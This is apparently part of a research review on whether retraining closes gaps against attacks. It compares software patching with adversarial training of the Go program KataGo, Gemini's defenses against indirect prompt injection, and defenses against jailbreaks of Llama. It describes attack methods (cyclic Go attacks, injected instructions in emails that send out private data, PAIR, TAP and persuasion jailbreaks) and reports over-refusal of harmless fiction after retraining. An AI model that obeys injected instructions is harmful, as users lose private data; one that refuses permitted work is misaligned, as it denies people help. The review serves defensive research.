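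### Whether old code gets safer

Finding a flaw improves a program only if the repair leaves fewer flaws to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether this was happening. His data could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If so, finding and patching flaws barely reduces the number left.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter made a more careful study of one operating system, OpenBSD. They chose it partly because its developers have long given priority to security, so a failure to improve there would suggest that other systems were unlikely to improve either. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, through the code's history to the versions that introduced them. The earliest version studied already contained 87 of them.

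Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. At least 61 percent of the lines in the final version had not changed since the first, so the drop was not a result of the old code disappearing. A statistical model fitted to the reports estimated that people had found about 68 percent of the old flaws, which would leave roughly 42 undiscovered.

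Progress was still slow. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported were still unreported after 2.6 years, and the true median must be longer because this figure excludes flaws nobody had found by the end of the study. Developers also added new flaws. The other 53 vulnerabilities arrived in later versions, which means developers added at least three new flaws for every five old ones that people found. Some of the densest clusters came with new security features, such as encryption software, though people may also have searched these features more closely for flaws.

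Reports would also have declined if researchers had lost interest in old OpenBSD code after 2001, even if the code had not improved. Vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, how skilled they were or how long they took, and Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not correct for this. The estimate of 42 remaining flaws has the same weakness, because it extrapolates from what people found with the methods they were using at the time. Only one of the seven statistical models that Ozment and Schechter tried fitted the data acceptably.

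Shi, Zou and colleagues found a similar result over a much longer period. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, they examined 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 22 years and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from nine years. They concluded that both programs had become more secure, with fewer flaws remaining, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. The improvement seems to come from repairing old code.

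These studies suggest that patching closes gaps on balance, but they provide little evidence about the quality of individual patches. When a fix was faulty, Ozment and Schechter used the date of the first attempt, so a flaw that took two or three patches to remove counts as a single flaw that developers repaired promptly.

### Patched flaws that return

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, has counted how often poor patches help attackers. It tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the developer has a fix ready. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Google Project Zero, 2021) reports that a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022 were variants of previously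 patched flaws. *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* (Paganini, 2023) gives Google's figure for the whole year as more than 40 percent of 41.

Most of the variants Stone discussed existed because the earlier patch was incomplete. The developer had blocked the reported attack route but left the underlying mistake, or a similar one nearby, unfixed. Such a patch resembles Retraining A in the worked example, which blocked only the known attacks and still passed the replay test. An attacker who reads the patch and tries something slightly different can still get in, with less effort than finding a new kind of flaw would take. Beer (2022) argues that variants are so common because attackers choose the easiest way in.

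A complete patch does not always last either. Stone (2022) also describes a flaw that developers fully fixed in 2013. The flaw later came back, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022, so a replay test passed in 2013 no longer showed that it was fixed.

These figures cover only the flaws that attackers chose and were caught using, and attackers favor flaws that are easy to find, so the figures do not measure how often patches fail. If developers issued thousands of patches and only a few dozen were incomplete, variants could still make up half of all exploited zero-days. Project Zero's counts therefore do not contradict the OpenBSD result, because a program can have fewer flaws every year while most of the successful attacks on it exploit the few that developers repaired badly.

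### Fuzzing a program that changes every day

OSS-Fuzz comes closest to the cycle of attack and retraining that AI developers describe. According to *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), it rebuilds each project once a day by default. It then reruns the inputs that triggered earlier bugs to make sure they no longer do (a replay test) and keeps searching for new inputs that trigger bugs (a re-optimization test). It repeats both tests automatically for as long as the project takes part.

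Studies reviewed by Kato and colleagues found that developers typically fix a bug about two days after OSS-Fuzz detects it. But the median time from the introduction of a bug to its repair was 324 days, so nearly all of the delay comes before detection. Another study found that OSS-Fuzz catches most regressions, which are faults caused by a recent change, within a week. The two results must describe different groups of bugs. Some new faults are in code that the fuzzer tests constantly, while others need an input so rare that the fuzzer takes a year or more to produce it.

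Code keeps changing, and the changes introduce new flaws, so years of continuous fuzzing have not reduced the findings to a few old, difficult bugs. About 77 percent of the bugs in a third study were recent. Kato and colleagues examined 15 C and C++ projects and found that developers had introduced at least one known vulnerability on 347 of 15,210 project-days, or about one day in 44.

It is therefore useful to search where the code has changed. Kato and colleagues trained a model to predict which days were risky, and its most useful input was how much of the newly changed code the regular fuzzing had reached. In a simulation, using these predictions to schedule extra fuzzing took about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a simpler rule that didn't use them.

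### Is the supply of bugs finite?

The value of searching for vulnerabilities depends partly on how many are left. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, describes the views of two well-known security writers. Dan Geer believes vulnerabilities are scarce enough for someone to buy up the world's supply. Bruce Schneier thinks they are plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the many easy ones greatly improves security.

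Spring disagrees with both and argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. He cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior, such as never revealing a password. Since no general method can list all of a program's vulnerabilities, he sees no reason to expect the search to ever finish. He would put more effort into distributing patches quickly and building systems that can tolerate a breach.

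The theorem is sound, but it shows only that no method works for every program, not that any particular program has endless flaws. Developers can sometimes prove that a specific program has a specific property, as Spring acknowledges, especially if they write the program and the proof together. Whether something counts as a vulnerability also depends on what the system's owner wants to forbid, so the list of vulnerabilities can grow even if the code doesn't change.

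The measurements cannot settle the dispute. Lohn and Jackson accept that the real number of flaws must be finite, but saw no sign that human searchers were approaching the limit. The OpenBSD data suggest that the supply of flaws shrinks, at least for searchers with the skills of that period. Both could be true if each kind of searcher can find only some of the flaws and new methods keep adding to what they can find. For a defender, the total supply matters less than how many flaws an attacker could find with a worthwhile amount of effort, and patching can reduce that number even if the total is unlimited.

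### A code fix and a weight update

Suppose a program reads a number from an image file and copies that many bytes into a 1,000-byte buffer without checking whether they fit. A fuzzer generates a file with the number 5,000, and the program crashes. A careless developer could reject only files with exactly that number. That patch would pass the replay test but stop almost nothing else. A competent developer would reject every number above 1,000. A colleague could then confirm, by reading one line of code, that the patch blocks all such files at that point in the program, including those nobody has ever generated.

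The repair protects only the code that runs through it. If another function copies bytes from the same file without a check, that flaw remains until someone finds and fixes it. Local repairs can therefore leave variants of a bug in place. Security patches tend to be small, and Shi and colleagues cite a study that found them more localized than other patches.

Retraining a chatbot on a jailbreak doesn't add a line like that one. The model may learn a rule as narrow as rejecting only the number 5,000 or as broad as rejecting everything above 1,000. Nobody can tell which by reading the weights, so the developer has to infer it from further attacks.

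A local patch that adds a check to one function does not protect a second function with the same flaw. A model, however, uses the same weights for many requests, so training it on one jailbreak could also block related ones that nobody has found. The update may also weaken the model's response to unrelated requests, causing "robustness negative flips". Finding out how often retraining helps and how often it harms requires experiments on models, because the history of software doesn't provide that evidence.

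Failures are also easier to trace in software. When OSS-Fuzz finds a crash, it does a binary search through the program's history, rebuilding and testing past versions to narrow the cause to a small set of changes. A model developer could search saved checkpoints the same way, but the search would identify a stretch of training rather than a line of code that someone can correct.

OpenBSD's old code became safer partly because most of it stayed the same, so each year of searching added to what people knew about those lines. A retraining run that adjusts all the weights leaves no part of the model unchanged. Earlier tests may still be a good guide if the update was small, but the developer has to test again to check, whereas a programmer can see which files a patch left alone.

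Developers can fix some failures of AI systems with ordinary code. If a program outside the model requires the user's approval for every payment, an attacker cannot skip that step by rewording a prompt injection, though the attacker may still trick the user into approving. This works because code can recognize a payment. Whether an answer would help someone build a weapon depends on what the text means, and nobody knows how to write that check in ordinary code, so developers train a model to make the judgment.

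## Does retraining protect against attacks it did not include?

The best evidence on how well retraining protects a model comes from experiments in which researchers retrained a model and then attacked it again. In the most detailed of these, defenders retrained a Go-playing program over many rounds. Another compares two generations of Google's Gemini under the same attack methods. Some smaller studies of language models go further and test attack methods that were not used in training.

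### The cyclic attack on Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when the experiments took place, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account from the research group FAR.AI, explains that the program's strength depends on its visit count, the number of moves it evaluates during the search. With only 64 visits per move, recent versions play better than any human.

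*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported a way to beat KataGo reliably. The attacker, another Go program, lets KataGo form a closed ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. An amateur would capture the small group inside the ring first, but KataGo does not respond to the danger until it can no longer save the ring. It then loses so many stones at once that it usually loses the game.

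The attacker loses to human amateurs, yet it beat KataGo in 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and in 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million. One of the researchers learned to carry out this "cyclic attack" without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) investigated whether training could remove the weakness. They considered Go a favorable case for the defender because KataGo is far better than any human, the rules limit what an attacker can do each turn, and people can easily teach beginners to avoid the trap. Every Go game also has a winner, which avoids the disputes that arise over whether a chatbot's answer was harmful.

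The attackers could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. Each trained by playing against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games.

### Retraining on hand-made positions

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022, its developer began starting 0.08 percent of those games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more such positions.

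The original attacker no longer won any games, so KataGo passed the replay test. It did much worse on the re-optimization test, in which researchers trained the attacker further against each new version of KataGo. The table shows how often the new attacker won when KataGo used 4,096 visits. A GPU-day is one day of computing on one V100, a data-center graphics processor.

| KataGo version | Games won by a newly trained attacker | Additional attacker training |
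|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defense | 97% | 2,223 GPU-days (from scratch) |
| May 2023 | 47% | about 1,155 GPU-days |
| December 2023 | 65% | 1,098 GPU-days |
| May 2024 | 75% | 293 GPU-days |

Tseng and colleagues report in their summary that further training raised the original attacker's win rate from 0 back to 92 percent, with 8 percent as much compute as the defense used. The summary does not include KataGo's visit count for the 92 percent result, so the figures in the table are easier to interpret.

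More search helped KataGo but did not stop the new attackers. At 65,536 visits, they still won 27 percent of games against the December 2023 version and 56 percent against the May 2024 version.

The last two rows also contain a second replay test. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the attacks on the December version to the training data. By May, the cyclic attacker that had won 65 percent of its games at 4,096 visits was winning 3 percent. Researchers then trained another attacker, which won 75 percent of its games. It still used the cyclic attack, but with larger, more oblong rings.

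The table shows no sign that attacks took more training to find after the defense was retrained, since the last attacker needed the least additional training. That may be partly luck. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker learned slowly because its training schedule was long and because it happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

They also found a different kind of attack, which leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, and training the attacker took 6 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Its win rate fell steeply above 1,024 visits. After the developer added positions from the attack to KataGo's training data, the same attacker won none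 of 200 games at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that people have already seen. In a separate experiment, Tseng and colleagues started again from the undefended June 2022 version and alternated between retraining KataGo and retraining the attacker:

1. They trained KataGo partly on games against the latest attacker, which made up 18 percent of its games. In the rest it played itself, to preserve its general skill. They stopped when its win rate against the attacker leveled off.
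2. They trained the attacker further against a frozen copy of the new KataGo. They stopped when it won most of its games at a chosen visit count or had used up its compute budget.
3. They repeated both steps, for nine rounds in all.

KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. With enough search, it also kept beating the attackers from previous rounds. Its win rate rarely reached 100 percent, although the attackers' strategy would lose to an amateur.

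The ninth version of KataGo then faced three attackers it had not trained against. One was the ninth attacker in the series. The other two started as attackers that predated the experiment and were then trained only against the ninth version. A dash means the paper's main results do not include that combination.

| Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
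| Fresh, from an early attacker that did not use the cyclic attack | 81% | 4% | – |
| Fresh, from the original cyclic attacker | 91% | 5% | – |

The 4 and 5 percent win rates are the best evidence in this experiment that retraining made attacks harder. Before the defense, the original attacker won 97 percent of games at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds of retraining, two new attackers could win often only if KataGo searched much less, and both had stopped improving by the end of their training. But they had trained against the ninth version for only about 1,240 and 211 GPU-days. The original attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days and made little progress for several hundred of them before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. With longer training, the new attackers might have made a similar jump.

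The ninth attacker in the series shows that attacks at high visit counts did exist. It had an advantage over the fresh attackers because it descended from attackers that had trained against every version of KataGo in turn. An attacker who follows a product from release to release would have a similar advantage.

The experiment also shows that a weak attacker can make a defense look strong. In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did badly once KataGo used 16 or more visits, so anyone who stopped after round eight might have concluded that retraining was working. The ninth attacker, which got more training, beat every version of KataGo, including those that had seemed robust. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

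Searching more than KataGo does not fully explain the attackers' wins. They used 600 visits, compared with KataGo's 512 in some of the tests. When the researchers switched off the attackers' search, the two fresh attackers and the gift attacker still won between 13 and 29 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

### Old gaps or new ones

KataGo passed the replay test and failed the re-optimization test. None of the automated attacks was a full new-method test, because the attackers all learned in essentially the same way. The gift attack was a new strategy, but the old method found it. There is little need to run the harder new-method test on a defense that has already failed re-optimization.

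Tseng and colleagues found that an attacker that could beat one version could generally beat all the earlier versions too. The ninth attacker's strategy therefore exploited a weakness that had been there from the start and that nine rounds of retraining had failed to remove, so these results do not show that retraining moved the gaps.

The same seems to be true of KataGo's official versions. The attacker trained against the May 2024 version also beat older ones. At 65,536 visits, it won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 version, while the attacker trained against that version won 27 percent. The gift attack never beat the June 2022 version, but the developer found that older networks also misjudged the positions it creates. He thinks the attacker had probably just specialized in leading one particular version into them.

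Two separately defended programs shared weaknesses. The ninth attacker had never trained against the December 2023 version, which had learned from hand-made positions, but it still beat that version in 66 percent of games at 256 visits and 36 percent at 4,096.

Defenses can also create new weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a vulnerability introduced by a defense against an earlier attack that exploited passing. But that defense is an optional setting, so this is weak evidence about retraining. The nine rounds of retraining also made the system slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final version was 107 points below the original on Elo, a rating system for players, and the original won 66 percent of their games.

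To a human player, the cyclic attacks are nearly identical. They differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it, but someone who knows how to answer one can answer all of them. KataGo learned a defense that was broader than the careless patch in the buffer example, since it won whole series of games against known attackers, but that fell well short of a general rule.

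### What attack and defense cost in Go

Defending KataGo against known attacks took little compute compared with training the attackers. Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In round four, for example, KataGo needed 8 GPU-days to learn to resist the previous attacker, and the next attacker needed 1,195. The researchers believe that a better training schedule would have saved about 420 of those.

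Tseng and colleagues also report that the ninth attacker used 26 percent as much training compute as its target, and the fresh attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits used 5 percent. These ratios seem to favor the attacker partly because the compute for the ninth version of KataGo includes about 21,700 GPU-days that the original version spent learning to play Go. A developer would need that training even if no one attacked the system.

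However, a defender must find an attack before training against it, so the 282 GPU-days leave out most of the compute required. Producing the ninth version also took 4,109 GPU-days for the first eight new attackers, so 94 percent of the additional compute went to finding attacks. With 1,401 GPU-days, about a third of the combined total, an outsider could train an attacker that usually won at 512 visits but did not win often at 4,096.

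People can copy some of the attacks without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the game records and then played against the December 2023 version. He needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the narrow attack trained against that version, with KataGo at 512 visits. When he used the larger rings from the attack on the May 2024 version, he won on his third attempt, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits. Retraining had made one form of the cyclic attack hard for a person to carry out but had left an easier form available.

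### A different architecture

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from the program's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board and might therefore miss a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The original attacker won 2.5 percent of games against the new program at 512 visits. After further training, an attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, a level at which the researchers estimate the program plays better than any human. Pelrine also beat it with a cyclic attack at that visit count.

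This experiment changed the program's design without training it on attacks, so it doesn't test retraining directly. It suggests that the convolutional network is not the main cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same blind spots gains little from exploring positions that would expose them. They leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would do better, and they cite another group's hybrid design that resisted cyclic positions better but was still vulnerable.

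All these results stop at May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, and the experiments did not cover them.

### Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5

Retraining might work better for language models than for Go programs, because language models can already recognize emails and instructions and so might learn a general rule from a limited set of examples. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on a model the company was about to release.

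In their tests, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar event that contains hidden instructions from an attacker. The conversation also contains something private, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends the private information to the attacker. The attacker does not know the conversation in advance, so a single injection has to work across many conversations.

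The researchers used three automated methods to search for injections:

- TAP uses a language model to write and revise injections, and sees only Gemini's responses.
- Actor-Critic also writes ordinary language, but it can see how likely Gemini is to make the harmful function call.
- Beam Search uses the same probability to choose random-looking text to add to the injection.

A fourth method generated thousands of variations of successful injections from the other three. Gemini 2.5 then trained on these attacks, paired with responses that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. The training data included attacks through the email function but none through the calendar function.

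The team replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent against Gemini 2.5. The team then ran the three search methods from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best injection from each search obtained a passport number.

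| Function and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47 percent, but the figure is in percentage points, as the average success rate fell from 89 to 42 percent. For an attacker who tried all three methods and kept the best, the rate would have fallen from 99.8 to 53.6 percent with email, which the training covered, but only from 100 to 94.6 percent with the calendar, which it did not.

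TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best injection against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0. The number fell from 2,700 to 2,160 for email and from 4,320 to 2,160 for the calendar. For the calendar, the best attack was nearly as reliable as before.

The protection seems to have extended at least partly to the calendar, where Actor-Critic's success rate fell by 37 points, compared with 25 points with email. Beam Search's success rate fell even more, from 98.6 percent to zero, but this has at least two possible explanations. Gemini 2.5 may have learned to ignore random-looking text in general, or the training may have made the probabilities a poor guide for the search without removing the injections that work. The team had seen signs of the second problem in tests of other defenses on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of 24 comparisons, injections adapted to a defense did worse than ones developed without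 it, which suggests that the adapted search was working poorly.

The comparison has two other limits. First, Gemini 2.5 was a new generation of the model, so the retraining was only one of many changes. Shi and colleagues think its greater ability probably made it more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. If so, the table understates what the retraining achieved. Second, the search methods had helped produce the training data, so the comparison tests the model against re-optimized attacks, not new attack methods.

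The training does not seem to have made Gemini less useful. Shi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, and conclude that adversarial training does not have to reduce a model's general abilities.

A much simpler defense was more effective in the calendar scenario. When the researchers added a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.0 only 10.8 percent of the time, even after adapting to the warning. With the same warning, it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 6.2 percent of the time. The warning could also stop an agent from sharing information when the user wants it to, so it isn't a complete replacement for retraining. But the result shows that an attack that succeeds 94.6 percent of the time against the model alone may succeed much less often against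 a system with other defenses.

### Attack methods left out of the training

The missing test, whether retraining protects against new attack methods, is easier to run on a small open model. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. Their attacker was another language model that learned to reword harmful requests through reinforcement learning. They gave it no examples of known jailbreaks, so it had to find its own. They then trained Llama to refuse about 800 of the rewordings that had worked.

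The model was tested with five attack methods from other research. Each response scored 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. The table gives average scores on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set.

| Attack method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (revises the request after each refusal) | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| TAP (explores many lines of revision) | 0.501 | 0.229 |
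| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 0.509 | 0.128 |
| PAP (persuasion techniques) | 0.646 | 0.298 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.040 | 0.115 |

Across these requests and another set of 100, the average score fell by 43.2 percent. This is evidence that retraining closes gaps, since the defender had not trained on any of the five methods. The attacks seem to share features, such as fictional scenarios and role play, that the model learned to recognize.

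Apart from translation, where scores were already low before retraining, retraining protected least against PAIR, which adapts to the model's refusals. On JailbreakBench, the model refused 11 percent of PAIR's requests both before and after retraining, so the lower score came entirely from less harmful answers. PAIR was also the most effective method on both sets of requests, before and after retraining. For an attacker who always used it, the average score would have fallen by only 20 to 28 percent.

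Markasserithodi and colleagues also tried prepared PAIR attacks from JailbreakBench, and none succeeded. That test used a different judge, so its results are not directly comparable with those for live PAIR, but the contrast matches the one between stored and fresh injections in the Gemini tests.

Retraining may have opened a gap for translated requests. The model refused 92 percent of them before retraining and 77 percent after. The researchers attribute the drop to a slight weakening of the model's safety training in other languages. However, the average score stayed low, and the same attack became slightly less effective on the other set of requests.

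Some of the improvement came from refusing too much. The retrained model answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but in another it answered only 44 percent of 250 harmless requests written to resemble dangerous ones. It answered only 8 percent of harmless requests set in games or fiction. Its score on a general test of conversation also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Many jailbreaks use fictional settings, so a model that refuses almost every request set in fiction will resist new jailbreaks of this kind even if it hasn't learned to distinguish them from harmless stories.

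Three other studies from 2026 add narrower evidence:

- *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trained a defense on one family of harmful prompts at a time and tested it across several. It rejected 96 to 98 percent of attacks whichever family it had trained on. Even a version that had seen only plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, did as well as one trained on three families. The defense may therefore have learned to detect the harmful request inside the jailbreak. But the comparison varied only the training data, so it can't show how the defense would fare against an attacker who studied it.
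- *MAGIC* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the attack success rate on a standard set of prompts fell from 36.5 to 2.3 percent, without a large increase in refusals of harmless requests. A fixed set of prompts is a much easier test than a fresh search.
- *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a filter that compares each request with stored examples. Its developers can respond to a new attack by adding examples, with no retraining. They did so, then re-optimized an attack against the updated filter, and found that the additions still helped. They do not claim that this would protect against adaptive attacks of other kinds.

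Stronger search methods that were not used in training have been more successful than PAIR. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign almost every time, and the UK AI Security Institute's automated search found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers. These results may therefore differ from the more encouraging ones mostly because the attackers put in more effort. Training on some attacks does protect a model against others, but much of that protection disappears when an attacker searches hard enough for weaknesses in the retrained model.

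### How varied the training attacks need to be

People who expect retraining to close gaps can reply that the training attacks in Go were too similar to one another. KataGo trained against nine attackers, each developed from the one before, and all nine used the cyclic attack.

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested whether variety in the training attacks matters. They repeated their training with the same model and settings, but replaced their own attacker's rewordings with successful PAIR attacks. The resulting model was much more resistant to PAIR but gained little against the methods least like PAIR. Its average score across the five methods fell by 28.6 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for the original training. The difference in protection against unfamiliar methods was larger than the difference between these averages, because the five methods included PAIR, which the second model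 had trained on.

Tseng and colleagues also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program, but their methods would need a lot of compute. Training an attacker took an average of 568 GPU-days per round, so 100 rounds would take about 57,000, more than the roughly 41,500 used to train the May 2024 version of KataGo. They propose looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or for a form of self-play in which a program meets many different opponents and might discover weaknesses like the cyclic one by itself.

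More rounds also helped in the language-model experiment. By the third round, the average score under the five methods had fallen 76 percent from its original level, though each round lowered it by less than the one before. KataGo also looked strong for several rounds, until an attacker with a larger training budget beat all its versions. A comparable test of the retrained Llama model would train a new attacker at length against the third-round version and compare its success with that of an equally well-trained attacker against the original.

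## Can defenders update faster than attackers adapt?

In the experiments with KataGo, Gemini and Llama, each retrained model stayed the same while researchers attacked it. A company can replace a deployed model while an attacker is still working on it. If she needs three weeks to break the model and the company replaces it after two, she may never get to use what she has found. This defense works only if the update arrives before she finishes and makes the work she has already done useless against the new model.

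### The advantage of choosing second

Suppose a developer has time to train a filter on only one kind of jailbreak, role-play or coded text, and an attacker has time to prepare only one. The table gives invented success rates for each attack against each filter.

| | Role-play attack | Coded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on role-play | 10% | 60% |
| Filter trained on coded text | 80% | 20% |

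If the developer chooses a filter first and the attacker knows the choice, she uses the kind of attack the filter wasn't trained on. The developer's best option is then the role-play filter, which limits her success rate to 60 percent. If the attacker has to choose first, the developer trains the filter on the attack she picked. Her best option is then the coded attack, which succeeds only 20 percent of the time.

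Choosing second, with knowledge of the other side's choice, never hurts. If *P*(*a*, *d*) is the success rate of attack *a* against defense *d*, then

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{d}\,P(a,d)\ \le\ \min_{d}\,\max_{a}\,P(a,d)$$

The attacker commits first on the left side, and the developer commits first on the right. For any attack *a* and defense *d*, the developer's best reply to *a* leaves a success rate no higher than *P*(*a*, *d*), and the attacker's best reply to *d* achieves a rate no lower than *P*(*a*, *d*). The left side therefore cannot exceed the right. The two sides are equal if one filter is the best choice against every attack, which is roughly what people who expect retraining to close gaps are hoping for.

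The developer can also choose the filter at random and keep the choice secret. If he deploys the role-play filter with probability 6 in 11, each attack succeeds about 42 percent of the time, so he recovers part of the advantage through secrecy.

The formula for adversarial training has the same form as the right side of the inequality, with the model's weights on the outside and the attack on the inside. The training prepares the model for an attacker who chooses an attack after the weights are set. OpenAI's loop for Atlas similarly tries to find attacks before outsiders do.

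Each time a company deploys a checkpoint, it commits to a defense before the attacker chooses an attack. The attacker usually can't see the weights, but she can send prompts and learn from the responses. When the company observes an attack and retrains on it, the company is the one responding. Retraining defeats attacks that nobody can revise, such as instructions already planted on thousands of webpages, but an attacker who is still working can adapt to the new checkpoint.

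The outcome then depends on how long each side takes. Suppose that the attacker needs *a* hours to break each new checkpoint, and that the company needs another *d* hours to notice the attack and deploy a checkpoint that blocks it. If the cycle repeats, the share of the time in which she has a working attack is

$$\frac{d}{a+d}$$

If an attacker needs 24 hours to find a working attack after each update, and the company needs 24 hours to respond to it, the attacker has a working attack half the time. If the company responds in six hours, this falls to 20 percent. But if the attacker can repair the old attack within one hour of each update, the share rises to 86 percent, even if the company still responds in six hours. When many attackers share what they find, the time that matters is how long the quickest of them needs.

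### Defenses that update during an attack

Some defenses can be updated without retraining the model. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a language model with fixed weights that draws on a store of safety rules. The store starts empty, and the system adds rules based on the jailbreak attempts it observes. It applies these rules to later messages, so the defense changes as an attacker keeps trying.

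Neither side clearly chooses second in this arrangement. The defense has learned only from the attacker's earlier messages, and she has seen its earlier responses but not its latest rule. Her position is closer to that in the example where the developer kept his choice secret. Such a defense could be most useful against long automated searches, like the UK AI Security Institute's 660,000-query search, because they rely on responses that may soon be out of date. But the defense can learn only from attempts it recognizes as attacks.

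Many defenses have no memory of earlier messages. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested such defenses in 21 scenarios. In each one, an attacking language model read the defender's earlier replies and changed its approach, while the defender treated every message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time on the first turn and 8.3 to 19.0 percent over 15 rounds.

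Repetition alone could explain much of that increase. An attack with a fixed 1 percent chance of success would work at least once in 15 independent tries about 14 percent of the time. The result therefore shows how much 15 rounds help an attacker, but not how much she gains by learning from the replies. A useful comparison would be a defender with memory, which could detect repeated attempts by the same sender.

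The benchmark also suggests that a company has many weaknesses to find before it can update its model. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker. Two defenders with similar overall results had different weaknesses. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 percent against GPT-5.4.

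### How quickly developers can retrain a filter

Retraining a small filter takes far less time and money than retraining the chatbot it protects, so most research on rapid updates concerns filters. In *Rapid Response*, published in November 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed that developers learn to block each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a filter that resists them all.

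Their best method starts from a single successful example of a jailbreak strategy. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at different harmful requests. The developer then trains the filter on these together with harmless prompts, and sets its threshold so that it refuses about as often as before. With one example from each of six strategies, the method reduced the attack success rate by 99.6 percent on new attacks of the same kinds, and by 93.6 percent on variants the filter had not seen, such as a strategy that switched to a different code.

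Training the filter on the full set of imitations, rather than only on copies of the original examples, cut the attack success rate from about 12 percent to about 1.3 percent across both kinds of test. Like Retraining B in the worked example, the method blocks attacks that nobody has yet used.

However, Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants in advance. They did not test an attacker who studied the retrained filter and looked for a way around it, and they acknowledge that such an attacker might exploit how the filter updates. They also assume that the company can recognize a jailbreak after it succeeds. They expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little harm, because the company can then fix the problem before the damage adds up.

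*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how well jailbreak detectors hold up over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests collected from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. In a stricter test that allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests, weekly retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 4 percent to 0.3 percent.

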